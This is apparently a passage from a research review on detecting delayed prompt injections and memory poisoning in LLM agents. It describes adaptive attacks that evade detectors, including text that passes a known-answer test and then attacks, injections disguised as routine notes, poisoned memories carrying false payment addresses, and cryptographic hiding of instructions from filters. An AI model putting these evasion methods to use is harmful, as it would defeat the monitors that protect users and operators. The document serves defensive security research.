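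DeFuse's 88% recall on new wording is strong evidence that it learned more than a list of phrases. But when the researchers raised the threshold until it flagged no harmless documents, recall averaged 35% and varied enormously between the ten divisions. They describe that figure as too unstable to use, but it still suggests that recall could be low on long documents, which need a threshold nearly that strict.

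The test is also easier than the one an operator faces, because the same team wrote the wording for both training and testing, and the attacker's underlying goals were the same in both. Szczepaniak and colleagues say that the ranking in their results reversed when they left one goal out of training, but they give no figures.

They also say they haven't tested DeFuse against an attacker who rephrases the condition to avoid detection. The division into halves doesn't substitute for such a test, because the new wording is selected at random, whereas an attacker would choose whatever scored lowest. DeFuse is particularly vulnerable to rephrasing because it responds to the surface form of a sentence, and, unlike some other detectors such as DataSentinel, it wasn't trained against a simulated attacker.

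### Checking a sequence of steps

All of these detectors judge one document or tool result at a time. A researcher at the University of Regina and Hadis Karimipour of the University of Calgary used 2,614 simulated multi-step attacks on agents with memory to study what such step-by-step evaluation can miss. The Regina researcher describes the work in an article for The Conversation, republished by Stuff. The study appeared in the journal IEEE Access, according to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты научились скрывать атаку в собственной памяти* ("AI agents have learned to hide an attack in their own memory").

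The study covered four types of attack: chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggering (in which the agent's behaviour changes on a cue) and slow drift. Evaluations of individual steps could miss cue-activated and slow-drift attacks until their effects appeared in later interactions. Risk also didn't rise steadily. In some attacks, the agent's behaviour looked worrying at one stage and more normal at the next before the harm occurred, so a tester might wrongly conclude that the danger had passed. The researchers recommend following an agent across a whole sequence of interactions.

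This finding agrees with the experiments on memory, but neither account lists detection rates or the checks the study used, so the study's results can't be compared with those for DeFuse or PIShield. The finding mainly concerns the agent's behaviour, so it matters most for attacks that leave no suspicious sentence for a text detector to find.

Testing a sequence before deployment is fairly straightforward. Yang and colleagues have built suitable material, including 31 sequences that mix four kinds of work across 680 sessions. Monitoring a sequence in use is harder because false alarms accumulate over time, as they do over the length of a document. A monitor that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless sessions would raise at least one false alarm in 45% of harmless 60-session sequences (1 − 0.99^60), assuming independent errors.

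Leong (2026), in *Forensic Trajectory Signatures for Agent Memory Poisoning Detection*, looks for attacks in the logged sequence of an agent's tool calls rather than in the wording of the text it reads. Attacks that pass through the agent's memory leave a different pattern from injections that bypass it, so an investigator can tell the two apart from the logs alone. A detector tuned to the memory pattern would probably miss a delayed injection that stayed in the conversation history.

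Finding the source matters because an operator who sees only the final misbehaviour may fix the wrong thing. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (*The Misattribution Gap*, 2026) argue that developers usually blame the model when an agent misbehaves, and that an attacker can deliberately exploit this. Retraining the model would leave a poisoned memory in place.

*DriftGuard* (2026) tries to find the memory responsible for a harmful action by measuring how much each memory changes what the agent does. In its example, a memory with suspicious wording is a decoy, and a normal-looking one supplies a fraudulent payment address. Only neutralising the normal-looking memory changes the harmful action. This kind of test could catch a planted fact that no text classifier would flag, but the simplest version has to rerun the agent without each retrieved memory in turn, so a request that drew on ten memories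 would need ten extra runs.

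## Experiments with attackers who adapt to the detector

Szczepaniak and colleagues did not change their attacks in response to the detectors they tested, but an attacker whose email gets blocked can reword it and try again. Since early 2025, researchers have tested many defences against adaptive attackers, who know or probe a defence and revise the attack in response. These attackers beat nearly every detector, but almost always with immediate injections, so applying the results to delayed injections requires some inference.

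### Why a fixed test set overstates a defence

Recall on a fixed test set is an average over attacks chosen in advance, but an attacker needs only one attack that gets through. Suppose a detector catches 99% of the versions of an attack that an attacker could write. If its errors are independent, an attacker who tries 100 versions has a 63% chance of getting at least one past it (1 − 0.99^100). An attacker who learns from each failure should do better.

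*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes the usual non-adaptive procedure. The researchers tuned attacks against Gemini 2.0 without a defence, then measured the same attacks again with a defence switched on. The results show only how well the defence stops attacks designed for an unprotected model.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) add that developers often use known attacks to build a defence and then test it on similar ones. Public collections of attacks are small, so a defence can fit them closely and still fail on new attacks. Image recognition had the same problem years earlier, when variants of simple, known attacks repeatedly defeated defences published at leading conferences.

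Fixed benchmarks can also make an agent look more vulnerable than it is. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, found that one such benchmark, Agent Security Bench, gave the agent the attacker's tools even when the agent had not selected them, then counted any use of those tools as a successful attack. When they let the agent choose its tools, the attack success rate fell from about 74% to 9%.

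In an adaptive evaluation, the attacker runs an injection against the defended system and revises it based on the result, repeating this until the injection works or the query budget runs out. The attacker can be a person, an optimisation algorithm or another language model. The outcome depends heavily on how much access the attacker has to the system. With white-box access, the attacker can read the model's parameters and calculate which changes to the text would help. With black-box access, the attacker can only send queries, and sees either the system's numerical scores or only its final output.

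### A detector trained against a simulated attacker

In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (March 2025), Zhan, Fang and colleagues gave an attacker white-box access to eight defences and two small agents, built on Vicuna-7B and Llama3-8B. An algorithm added a string to each injection and altered the string step by step to make the agent call the attacker's tool and, where there was a detector, to make it classify the text as harmless. On 100 test cases, these attacks succeeded more than 50% of the time against every defence. Injections without the string had succeeded against the undefended agents 56% of the time on Vicuna and 9% on Llama.

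The detectors lost most of their recall when the attacker adapted to them. A classifier from the company Protect AI flagged 61% of the plain injections, but only 1% of the adapted ones on the Vicuna agent and 10% on the Llama agent. Another detector, which flags improbable text, caught 65% of the optimised strings when they were mostly gibberish, but only about 1% once the attacker used an algorithm that writes more fluent strings.

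A month later, *DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) presented a detector trained with such an attacker in mind. It builds on known-answer detection, in which the system instructs a separate language model to repeat a secret key and ignore the document being tested, which comes after the instruction. If the model fails to return the key, something in the document has probably overridden the instruction, and the system flags the document.

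DataSentinel makes the detection model deliberately easier to hijack, so that an injection is more likely to reveal itself. The training is a game between two players. The simulated attacker looks for a document c that gets past the detector and also works on the application's own model. The detector then adjusts to catch the documents the attacker found. In simplified notation, the objective is

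min over g of { average of max over c of [ −ℓ(k, g(c)) − α·ℓ(y, f(c)) ] + β · average of ℓ(k, g(x)) }

Here g(c) is the detection model's response when its test instruction precedes document c, k is the secret key, f(c) is the application's response to the document, y is the response the attacker wants, and x is a harmless document. The loss ℓ measures how far a response is from its target, and α and β are weights, both set to 1. In the inner maximization, the attacker makes both losses small, so that the detection model returns the key and the application gives response y. The outer minimization trains the detection model to return the key for harmless documents but not for attacked ones. Training alternates between the two steps for three rounds and takes about three hours on one graphics processor.

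Liu and colleagues tested DataSentinel on seven language tasks, such as spam detection and summarisation, with nine existing attacks. It had a false-positive rate close to zero and missed at most 7% of the injections. They also built three adaptive attacks, the strongest of which had white-box access to everything except the secret key and ran for 50 rounds of optimisation. DataSentinel missed at most 6% of these attacks, except when the application's task and the attacker's task were both sentiment analysis, where it missed 87%. In that case, the attacker needs only text that influences the answer, not an instruction. This suggests that planted false facts may also be hard to detect, since they lack an instruction too.

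The training game was narrower than the formula suggests, because searching over every possible document would have taken too much computation. The simulated attacker could change only a short string placed between the harmless text and the injected instruction. DataSentinel therefore learned to withstand the best attack of that kind, but the objective does not guarantee that it can withstand other kinds.

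Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues responded in July 2025 with *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM*. Their attack reduced detection to as little as 1.5% and succeeded up to 88% of the time, without white-box access or optimisation. It works because the document and the detector's test share one prompt. The injected text instructs the detection model to return the key that passes the test if the test is present, and instructs the application to carry out the attack if it is absent. DataSentinel's training makes the detector more vulnerable, since a model that readily follows injected text will also follow the instruction to return the key.

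Liu and colleagues had already tried a handwritten attack based on a similar idea, and DataSentinel detected nearly all instances of it outside sentiment analysis. When a defence stops an adaptive attack written by its own developers, they may have tested only a weak version of that attack.

### Twelve defences against a stronger search

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 defences, some against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks, in which users try to make a model break its own rules. They assumed an attacker with ample computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much computation it would take. Against most of the injection defences, a language model rewrote candidate attacks and kept the variants that scored best. When a detector was in place, the attacker saw its verdict and confidence score. More than 500 people also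 attacked the defences in an online competition.

| Defence | How it works | Adaptive attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Protect AI detector | Text classifier | Over 90% |
| PromptGuard (Meta) | Text classifier | Over 90% |
| Model Armor (Google) | Proprietary filter | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | Text classifier | 71% |
| MELON | Reruns the agent without the user's request | 76%; 95% with knowledge of the defence |
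| DataSentinel | Known-answer detection | Bypassed in every case |
| Spotlighting | Marks retrieved text so the model can tell it from instructions | Over 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the data | Over 95% |
| Meta-SecAlign | Model trained to ignore injections | 96% |

Spotlighting and sandwiching had let through as few as 1% of a benchmark's fixed attacks, and Meta-SecAlign about 2%. Nasr and colleagues used different tasks for different defences, so their results can't be used to rank the defences. In the DataSentinel test, for example, the attacker had to make a model do spam detection instead of sentiment analysis, or the reverse. The redirected model reached over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task, about the same as with no defence.

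Many of the texts that got past the classifiers looked like routine office notes about a policy or a required step. A classifier given only the document can't distinguish such a note from a real one, and lowering the threshold to catch it would also flag genuine notes. Nasr and colleagues found that their attacks still worked against several detectors combined.

On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69% and the human participants collectively in 100%. The 100% figure combines the attempts of hundreds of people, so it doesn't mean that any one attacker would succeed every time.

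### Rewriting what comes in, and checking what goes out

Bhagwatkar and colleagues proposed the Sanitizer, a language model that rewrites each tool result before the agent reads it, keeping what the user's task needs and removing anything that looks like an injection. With GPT-4o as the agent's model, the Sanitizer reduced the success rate of AgentDojo's fixed attacks from 57.7% to zero. It also reduced the share of harmless tasks the agent completed from 83% to 74%.

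They then attacked it in three stages on AgentDojo's Slack tasks, moving to the next stage only where the previous one had failed. The first stage used the benchmark's existing attacks. The second used seven templates that disguised the injection as trustworthy background information. In the third, a language model revised the attack over ten rounds, using information about the defence, feedback from it, and examples of earlier successes and failures. The table shows the share of cases in which each stage added a success.

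| Defence | Existing attacks | Deceptive templates | Ten adaptive rounds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 8.0% | 64.0% | 3.5% | 75.5% |
| Sanitizer | 0.0% | 12.5% | 17.5% | 30.0% |

Seven new templates were enough to cause most of PromptArmor's failures, before any attack was adapted to it. This suggests that its good results on standard benchmarks depended on how recognisable the attacks were. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* also used fixed attacks in its memory tests of PromptArmor.

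Bhagwatkar and colleagues conclude that an attacker needs to be considerably more capable to get past the Sanitizer. The comparison with PromptArmor supports this, but the attacker had only ten rounds. They also say that the Sanitizer had appreciable failures only in the adaptive stage, although their results include a 12.5% failure rate on the fixed templates.

Deep, Emmons and colleagues gave an automated attacker up to 500 rounds of ten attacks each in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (April 2026). The attacker had black-box access and played the user, so the injections were direct rather than hidden in a document. It tried to extract three secrets from a chatbot's system prompt. Gemini 2.5 Pro powered both the attacker and the chatbot, with its built-in safety filters off.

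Of the nine configurations, only the two with output filtering leaked nothing. An output filter is ordinary application code that compares the model's response with the system prompt and blocks any response that repeats part of it. Input screening, which combined fixed patterns with a language model classifier, lasted 39 rounds before a major leak. Of the other defences used alone, two that relied on instructions to the model lasted longest, at 247 and 277 rounds. Both had looked strong in a 25-round trial.

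The zero leak rate may miss some leaks, because the filter blocked only exact strings and the researchers' scoring looked only for exact strings. A response that spelled out a secret in code or paraphrased the system prompt could have passed the filter and counted as no leak, a weakness Deep and colleagues acknowledge. They report 15,000 attacks against the filter but describe six runs of 5,000 each, which would make 30,000. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells AI security testing, and the paper recommends its product.

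In the study, defences that each failed badly alone worked better in combination. When the researchers combined all the defences except the output filter, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something. The worst leak scored 0.10 on a scale where a single secret scores 0.30, so the combination leaked fragments but no complete secret in 500 rounds.

An output filter works here because the developer knows the secrets in advance. An agent's harmful actions are harder to list, since a payment or an email may be harmful or not depending on what the user wants. The closest equivalent is a policy that limits tool calls. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested such a system, Progent, on three AgentDojo applications. Progent cut attack success from 25.8% to 4.2%, and a handwritten adaptive attack reached only 2.6%. Because the adaptive attack did worse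 than the standard one, it was an undemanding test and doesn't establish how Progent would do against a search like that of Nasr and colleagues.

### Agent swarms against the newest models

By autumn 2026, leading models resisted most of the attacks that had worked a year earlier. In November, *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) tested whether a stronger attacker could still succeed. The attacker was a group of 16 cooperating agents in eight teams. They shared notes and saw one another's best attempts, but not the target's reasoning. Each could query the target 20 times, for up to 320 queries per scenario. The agents started with a list of strategies from earlier runs against an older Gemini model.

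The table shows the share of scenarios that each model resisted when Gemini 4 Argon, the strongest attacker, powered the swarm.

| Target model | Resisted 150 queries | Resisted the full budget |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1% | 1% |

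These percentages are shares of the 100 scenarios, and a model resisted a scenario only if every query failed. Attacks therefore succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon in 34 scenarios. If the swarm used its full budget on the other 66, it made over 21,000 failed queries in them, and the attack success rate would be 34% per scenario but less than 0.2% per query. With only 100 scenarios, the 95% interval for the 66% resistance rate is about 56% to 75%.

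The attacker tried to make the model carry out harmless tool calls unrelated to the user's request, such as logging a set of health readings during a session about tutoring. Kurakin and colleagues chose harmless goals to measure whether a model follows instructions from the wrong source when it can't rely on recognizing that an action is dangerous. The same model might refuse more often if the goal were theft. An attack succeeded only if the arguments in the tool call were nearly exact, which made the attacker's job harder.

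The results depended heavily on the strength of the attacker. When Gemini 3.8 Flash powered the swarm, Gemini 4 Argon resisted all or nearly all the scenarios for 150 queries. The strongest attacker also did better when it could learn from experience. Against Gemini 3.8 Flash, it failed to break 34% of scenarios with a fixed list of strategies, but only 5% when it started with an empty list and added what it learned from each success. A security rating based on one year's attackers may not hold once better attacking models are available.

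The Gemini models ran without Google's outside classifiers and other protections, so the main results don't measure what a detector would add. In one small test with those protections on, the swarm broke 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios on Gemini 3.6 Flash within 25 queries. The tasks, goals, attacking model and budget all differed from those in the main experiment, so it remains unknown how much the protections helped.

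Companies' own figures can look much better. According to Kurakin and colleagues, Google's October 2026 safety report on Gemini 4 Argon gives attack success rates below 1% for recent Gemini models and some Claude models on attacks from the Gray Swan arena, a public competition in which people try to hijack agents. These were transferred attacks, meaning that the testers reused attacks developed against other models. The result shows that old attacks rarely work on a new model, but the test didn't measure how the model fares against an attacker who adapts to it.

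None of these tests covered injections that act on a later cue, and neither did Gray Swan's test for the *Beam Model Technical Report*. Kurakin and colleagues scored only the model's next turn after the injection, and Zhan and colleagues evaluated a single exchange with the user.

### What carries over to delayed injections

Attackers who adapt to a text classifier can probably evade it almost as easily with delayed injections as with immediate ones. A classifier scores the words of a document, and its score doesn't depend on when the agent will act on them. An attacker who can reword a command until PIGuard passes it can do the same with a conditional one. Szczepaniak and colleagues tested neither DeFuse nor the retrained PIGuard against such an attacker.

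Detectors that run a trial may be even weaker against delayed injections. Known-answer detection flags a document that takes over a model during the test, but a delayed injection's cue is absent then, so the model would probably return the key and the document would pass. MELON, another defence that Nasr and colleagues broke, reruns the agent with a request to summarise the tool outputs and flags an injection if the agent makes the same tool calls. A delayed injection causes no harmful call in either run when it is first read. When the user later gives the cue, only the real run would contain it, so the harmful call would probably not appear in both runs. These are inferences from how the detectors work, because the published attacks on both used immediate injections. Those attacks succeeded by making text behave differently during the check than in use, which a delayed injection already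 does.

Delay also makes things harder for the attacker. To test a version, the attacker has to run the conversation through to the cue, or through a memory write and a later session, so each trial takes more effort and gives less information about what went wrong. The optimised strings of Zhan and colleagues were trained to control only the agent's first action after reading, and helped least with the second step of a two-step theft. Such a string might lose its effect by the next turn, and would probably be destroyed if the agent saved a paraphrase to memory. Plain-language attacks like those that beat the classifiers should survive better.

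The few experiments that combine adaptation with delay agree with these expectations, including Trojan Hippo, a study of attacks on agent memory. Pulipaka and colleagues, Yang and colleagues, and SafeBreach also had more success after adapting their attacks to the target. None of these studies reports recall for a dedicated detector of delayed injections under attack, and the percentages for immediate attacks can't substitute for it.

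### Whether detection can be a security boundary

Deep and colleagues take the strictest view of detection, arguing that application code must enforce security limits. They reason that attackers can phrase a malicious input in endless ways, while a developer can list the secrets that must not leak. David C, in advice for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, similarly recommends putting more design effort into rules that don't depend on a model's judgment. Choudhary and colleagues argue more narrowly that known-answer detection is insecure by design because it relies on the output of a model the attacker can influence.

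Others defend detection as one layer among several. Liu and colleagues see it as a complement to a model that is only partly robust, and Bhagwatkar and colleagues value the Sanitizer because attackers need more capability to defeat it. Nasr and colleagues broke every detector they tried, but they still consider detectors useful, though limited, because they are easy to deploy and stop some unsophisticated attacks. Kurakin and colleagues also recommend several layers of defence instead of relying on the model's training.

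The two positions are mostly compatible in practice, since almost nobody in this literature claims that a detector alone can protect an agent with dangerous tools. They differ on how much it helps to make attacks harder, which depends on what the attacker can observe. An attacker can download an open detector such as PIGuard and test attacks on it privately, so the defender never sees the failed attempts. With a commercial assistant, the attacker can open an account and act as the victim, including giving the cue, but the provider may notice hundreds of blocked attempts from one account.

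The effort per victim also depends on how long a successful attack keeps working. If one wording works on every user of an assistant, the attacker can search for it once and reuse it on thousands of victims. Transferred attacks have had low success on recent models, which suggests that a new model can force the attacker to search again. A delayed injection planted before the update could remain in the assistant's stored memory for a user, but its wording would have been tuned to the old model.

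## What theory says about the limits of screening

Breaking a dozen defences does not prove that a better one is impossible. A few limits on screening follow from logic or arithmetic and apply to any detector of a given kind. Others come from formal proofs, but ordinary delayed injections mostly don't meet the assumptions of those proofs.

### Watching behaviour before the cue

The simplest limit applies to monitors that see only the agent's tool calls and replies. Suppose an agent reads a document containing a delayed injection, and makes the same tool calls and gives the same reply as it would with a clean copy. Any such monitor gets identical input in both cases, so it must flag both or neither. If its decisions are partly random, its recall equals its false-positive rate, which is no better than flagging documents at random.

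When behaviour differs slightly, the monitor gains slightly:

recall − false-positive rate ≤ D

D is the largest difference between the two cases in the probability of any set of behaviours. If the agent acts too early on 0.3% of planted documents and otherwise behaves normally, D is 0.3%. In the paired test by Szczepaniak and colleagues, five of the seven models made a harmful tool call at first reading in at most 0.3% of pairs, so a monitor watching for those calls would have caught at most that share of injections in those models. The figure covers only tool calls, and replies can reveal more. In Rehberger's attack on Gemini's memory, the summary repeated the planted request.

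This argument doesn't apply to a check that reads the text. In the notation of Li and colleagues, an agent carries state s(t+1) out of the interaction in which it reads the document. If that state were the same with and without the injection, the agent would be equally likely to do harm when the cue arrived. A delayed injection that works must therefore change the state, so there is a change for a check that reads the state to find. This is an inference from the definition, and it doesn't guarantee that a check will recognise the change, which may be only a few digits in a false product number.

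Szczepaniak and colleagues likewise attribute the detectors' misses to "distribution shift, not intrinsic undetectability", and their results with retrained detectors support this for familiar wording. *MemPoison* makes the stronger claim that any check made when an agent writes to memory has a structural blind spot. It sorts attacks into three levels: a single openly harmful record, a claim spread over several plausible records, and a record that stays dormant until a cue. Simple consistency checks greatly reduced the first kind but did not reliably stop the other two.

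The phrase "structural blind spot" is too strong for the study's example of a dormant record, an instruction to copy an outside address on a monthly report, because a text classifier could find both the condition and the address. The phrase better suits the example of a spread-out claim, in which three ordinary remarks about a company's servers together direct the agent to the attacker's machine. Even then, a check against the company's real web addresses could flag the remark containing the false one.

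### Trying possible cues in a sandbox

A defender can try to make the injection act early by testing the document in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the agent whose tools have no real effects. The tester sends the agent a series of possible user messages and watches for harmful calls. If each of m independent trials matches the cue with probability q, the chance of at least one match is

1 − (1 − q)^m

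With q = 0.001 and m = 100, the chance that at least one trial matches the cue is about 9.5%. Raising it to 95% would take about 3,000 trials per document. The agent must also act when the cue matches, and if it does so 34.2% of the time, as Grok-4.20 did in the paired test, 100 trials would expose the injection about 3.4% of the time.

False alarms accumulate in the same way. If the agent does something suspicious in 0.1% of trials with harmless documents, 100 trials would flag 9.5% of them. Planted documents would also set off false alarms. If these are independent of real alarms, the test would flag about 18% of documents planted with a q = 0.001 cue when the agent always acts on a match, and about 13% when it acts on 34.2% of matches. At 13%, the test would barely distinguish planted documents from harmless ones.

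Trials are more likely to include the cue when it is common. With q = 0.1, 20 trials have an 88% chance of including it at least once. If the tester samples from messages that users actually send, q is also the chance that a user's next message contains the cue. An injection with a 90% chance of escaping 100 trials then has a 90% chance of staying dormant through the user's next 100 messages.

Attackers can avoid this trade-off by choosing a cue that the victim is likely to supply but a tester isn't. Szczepaniak and colleagues describe conditions tied to a particular user, type of work or date, though they didn't test them. A tester can change the sandbox's clock to trigger a date condition, but can't easily reproduce everything a particular employee will have open next month.

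*MemPoison* has a measure that illustrates the tester's problem. The researchers remove one memory, run the agent again and record how much the response changes. They do this in an ordinary context and again in the context that contains the cue:

activation shift = influence with the cue − influence without it

A dormant record should have a large shift. The researchers could calculate this shift because they had written the cue, but a defender would have to guess the cue first.

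### What a check can use at each point

Different detectors suit each of the four points where a system can check for injections, as the table shows. Most of these pairings are inferred from how the detectors work rather than from a test covering all four points.

| Point | Possible sign of a delayed injection | Detectors that could use it | What could still get past |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reading | Conditional wording, or an order in retrieved text | Text classifiers, probes on a model's activations, a large model acting as judge | A false fact with no order or condition |
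| Writing to memory | An untrusted source, or a conflict with older records | Source rules, consistency checks, anomaly scores | Plausible records that mislead only in combination |
| Retrieval | A record that has little to do with the request, or gives orders | Trust-weighted search, a model that judges relevance | A relevant record that is false |
| Action | A tool call the user didn't ask for, or a value from an untrusted source | Rules on tool calls, comparison with the request, source tracking | The right tool with a wrong value of unknown origin |

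*The Price of Safety* describes some write-time checks that score each new record by how much its meaning differs from that of existing records. Such a score could expose an odd instruction but might miss a false bank account number, which would be close in meaning to the true one. One check at retrieval uses each retrieved passage separately to answer the request and then combines the answers, so several sound records would outweigh one poisoned record. This would help little when only one record holds the value the agent needs, as in the attacks with corrupted facts.

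Writing to memory can also remove evidence. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* describes an experiment in which an agent's notes sometimes stated a user's claim more confidently than the user had. A check that relies on wording would then miss the user's doubt if it ran on the notes rather than the original remark.

Duplicates defeat the simplest form of DriftGuard's test, which reruns the agent without each memory in turn. If two records contain the same false address, removing only one doesn't prevent the harm, so neither appears to have any influence. *MemPoison* also removes records in pairs, which would detect the duplicates, but ten memories require testing 45 pairs. *MemPoison* argues that pairs matter for claims spread over several records, but if every fragment is necessary, removing any one prevents the harm, so the simple test should work.

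### What the impossibility proofs assume

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that for some language models no fast filter can distinguish harmful prompts from innocent ones. Their main proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to create but slow to solve. The solver has to find the remainder of

r^(2^t) divided by n

where n is the product of two primes. With r = 2, t = 10 and n = 77, a solver squares 2 ten times, keeping only the remainder after each division by 77, and gets 16. The puzzle's creator knows that 77 is 7 × 11 and can take a shortcut. The exponent 2^10 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, so the answer is 2^4 = 16. Real puzzles use enormous primes and a very large t. Cryptographers believe that a solver without the primes must do the squarings one after another, however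 many computers are available.

In the proof, the attacker encrypts a harmful instruction using the puzzle's answer as the key. The puzzle and the encrypted text together look like random bits. The attacker feeds those bits to a text generator in place of its usual random numbers, so they determine which words it chooses for an innocent-looking prompt. The target model recovers the bits from the words, solves the puzzle, decrypts the instruction and obeys it. A filter without time to solve the puzzle can't distinguish the prompt from the generator's ordinary output.

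The result requires that time-lock puzzles exist, that innocent prompts vary enough to hide the bits, and that the filter runs much faster than the model and can't see the model's internals. The target model must also decode such messages. Ball and colleagues built their theoretical model to do this, and they accept that its behaviour may be contrived. They defend the result by pointing to cryptography, where flaws that looked artificial have led to real attacks. In 2016, thieves used such a flaw in a contract on the Ethereum blockchain to steal over $60 million.

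The theorem is a fair warning against overconfidence, but it doesn't apply to ordinary delayed injections, which state their condition or false fact in readable text. The agent needs no hidden decoder to understand them, and a detector as small as DeFuse can recognise many of the conditional ones. An attacker could ask an agent with coding tools to decode a hidden message, but that request would be readable. Some detectors also fall outside the theorem's assumptions. PromptArmor may use a model as capable as the agent's, and a probe can read the agent's own activations.

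Two further theorems cover slower, more powerful filters, but only if the model and the attacker cooperate through a shared secret or a published encryption key. Such cooperation is closer to a backdoored model than to a planted email. Another theorem covers filters on the model's output, including filters that run longer than the model. It applies when harm is hard to recognise. When harm is easy to recognise, Ball and colleagues note, an output filter is trivial to build. The theorem therefore doesn't prevent a rule against payments to unknown accounts from working. It is more relevant to a memory that subtly biases an assistant's advice, although the proof's example of hard-to-recognise harm is again artificial.

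In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) consider users who try to extract forbidden content from a model. One of their arguments uses Rice's theorem, which says that no procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. A filter therefore can't reliably classify every program that a prompt might contain. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory and handle inputs of limited length. The theorem also doesn't rule out a filter that rejects every program it can't verify, though such a filter would reject many harmless ones. A planted sentence with one plain condition is much easier to screen than an arbitrary program.

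The second argument is about encoded output. If a model can apply any reversible code and the recipient may know how to reverse it, any permitted text could be an encoded version of a forbidden one, so a filter that judges by meaning must allow everything or nothing. For a delayed injection, this matters mainly when the agent sends data out, since an attacker could have it encode a stolen file to avoid a filter that looks for exact strings. But the planted text would have to specify the code or refer to one the agent knew, and a check at first reading could look for that.

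Glukhov and colleagues' third argument comes closest to attacks on real agents. In what they call a mosaic prompt, a user obtains harmless parts in separate conversations and assembles them into something harmful. Their example is a program that secretly records typing, which a user could build from an ordinary email, a function that logs keystrokes and a function that sends a file. A filter that examines one conversation at a time has no information about the others. In the multi-record attacks of *MemPoison*, the agent assembles the parts when it retrieves them together. The argument then applies to any check that examines one record at a time, but a check at retrieval can examine the records together.

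In the extreme version, a user who can obtain only two permitted replies treats them as 0 and 1 and extracts a forbidden text one bit at a time. A 1,000-character text at eight bits per character would take 8,000 requests, so a limit on requests would make the extraction slow and conspicuous. Glukhov and colleagues recommend established security measures of this sort, including user monitoring and access controls.

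*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) studies wrappers that rewrite prompts before a model reads them. It proves that if a wrapper's output changes smoothly with the prompt, the wrapper can't both leave every safe prompt unchanged and repair every unsafe one. For example, if prompts are ordered on a line by risk and only those below 0.5 are safe, a smooth wrapper that leaves 0.49, 0.499 and 0.4999 unchanged must also leave the unsafe prompt at 0.5 unchanged. The result could be relevant to rewriting defences such as the Sanitizer, but the paper excludes systems whose classifiers can reject a prompt, as most detectors do.

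*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that if a model converts instructions and data into numbers in the same way, no defence within its pipeline can guarantee a failure rate of zero. This formally supports the view that prompt injection has no complete fix in today's models. The theorem concerns worst-case guarantees, so it is compatible with a failure rate of 30% or one in a billion. It does not distinguish between immediate and delayed injections.

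### Repeated attempts

Even if theory set no limit on detection, an attacker who can keep trying could get past a detector that sometimes misses. If a detector misses 3% of injections and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 gets through is 1 − 0.97^50, or about 78%. An injection that gets through succeeds only if the agent carries it out. If the agent carries out 34.2% of the injections that reach it, and the rate is the same for those the detector misses, the chance that at least one of the 50 succeeds is about 40%.

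Rate limits lower both figures by reducing the number of attempts. With five attempts instead of 50, the chance of getting past the detector falls to 14%. If an operator blocks a sender after three flagged messages, the chance that a message gets through before the block is 1 − 0.97^3, or about 9%. However, an attacker can use new addresses, or test wording privately on a downloaded detector. The operator also has to let old flags expire, because at a 1% false-positive rate an innocent sender would collect three flags in about 300 messages.

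Attempts are rarely independent. A detector that always gives the same text the same score will either block or pass all 50 copies of an injection, so the chance of getting at least one through stays at 3%. If the attacker learns from each failure, the chance can rise well above the 78% expected from 50 independent attempts.

Li and colleagues' experiment with repeated cues on Qwen3.5-Plus shows that predictions can be badly wrong when they assume attempts are independent. Based on the success rates at the first cue, independence would predict that 65% of the instructions stored in memory and 47% of those in skills would have worked after a second cue. The actual totals were 86% and 29%. The experiment tested whether cues activated text the agent had already stored, rather than whether injections evaded a detector, but it shows that the success rate for one attempt can't predict the rate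 for several.

### Rare attacks and false alarms

Suppose one document in 10,000 contains an injection, and a detector has 99% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. In a million documents, the detector flags 99 of the 100 malicious ones and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so only about 1% of its alarms are real. Khodayari and colleagues found injections on eight in a million pages on the public web. At that rate, only about one alarm in 1,260 would be real. Their count is a lower bound, and the rate in an inbox may be quite different. The false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.01% for half the alarms to be real at one injection in 10,000.

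A second detector can help if it makes different mistakes. Take two detectors with the same rates and independent errors. The operator can use them in two ways:

| Rule | Recall | False-positive rate | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag only if both agree | 98.01% | 0.01% | About 50% |
| Flag if either does | 99.99% | 1.99% | About 0.5% |

Requiring detectors to agree before flagging an input removes most false alarms but lets more injections through, while flagging whenever any one detector does has the reverse effect. Neither rule helps much if the detectors make the same mistakes. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) reports a small test in which Meta's PromptGuard 2 and a classifier from Protect AI each caught all three overt attacks included as controls, but neither flagged any of 19 bundles of test material. On five sample payloads, PromptGuard 2 flagged none and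 the Protect AI classifier flagged three, so they didn't always fail together. The samples are too small to estimate how often they would fail together, and the classifiers' length limits may have cut off some of the input text.

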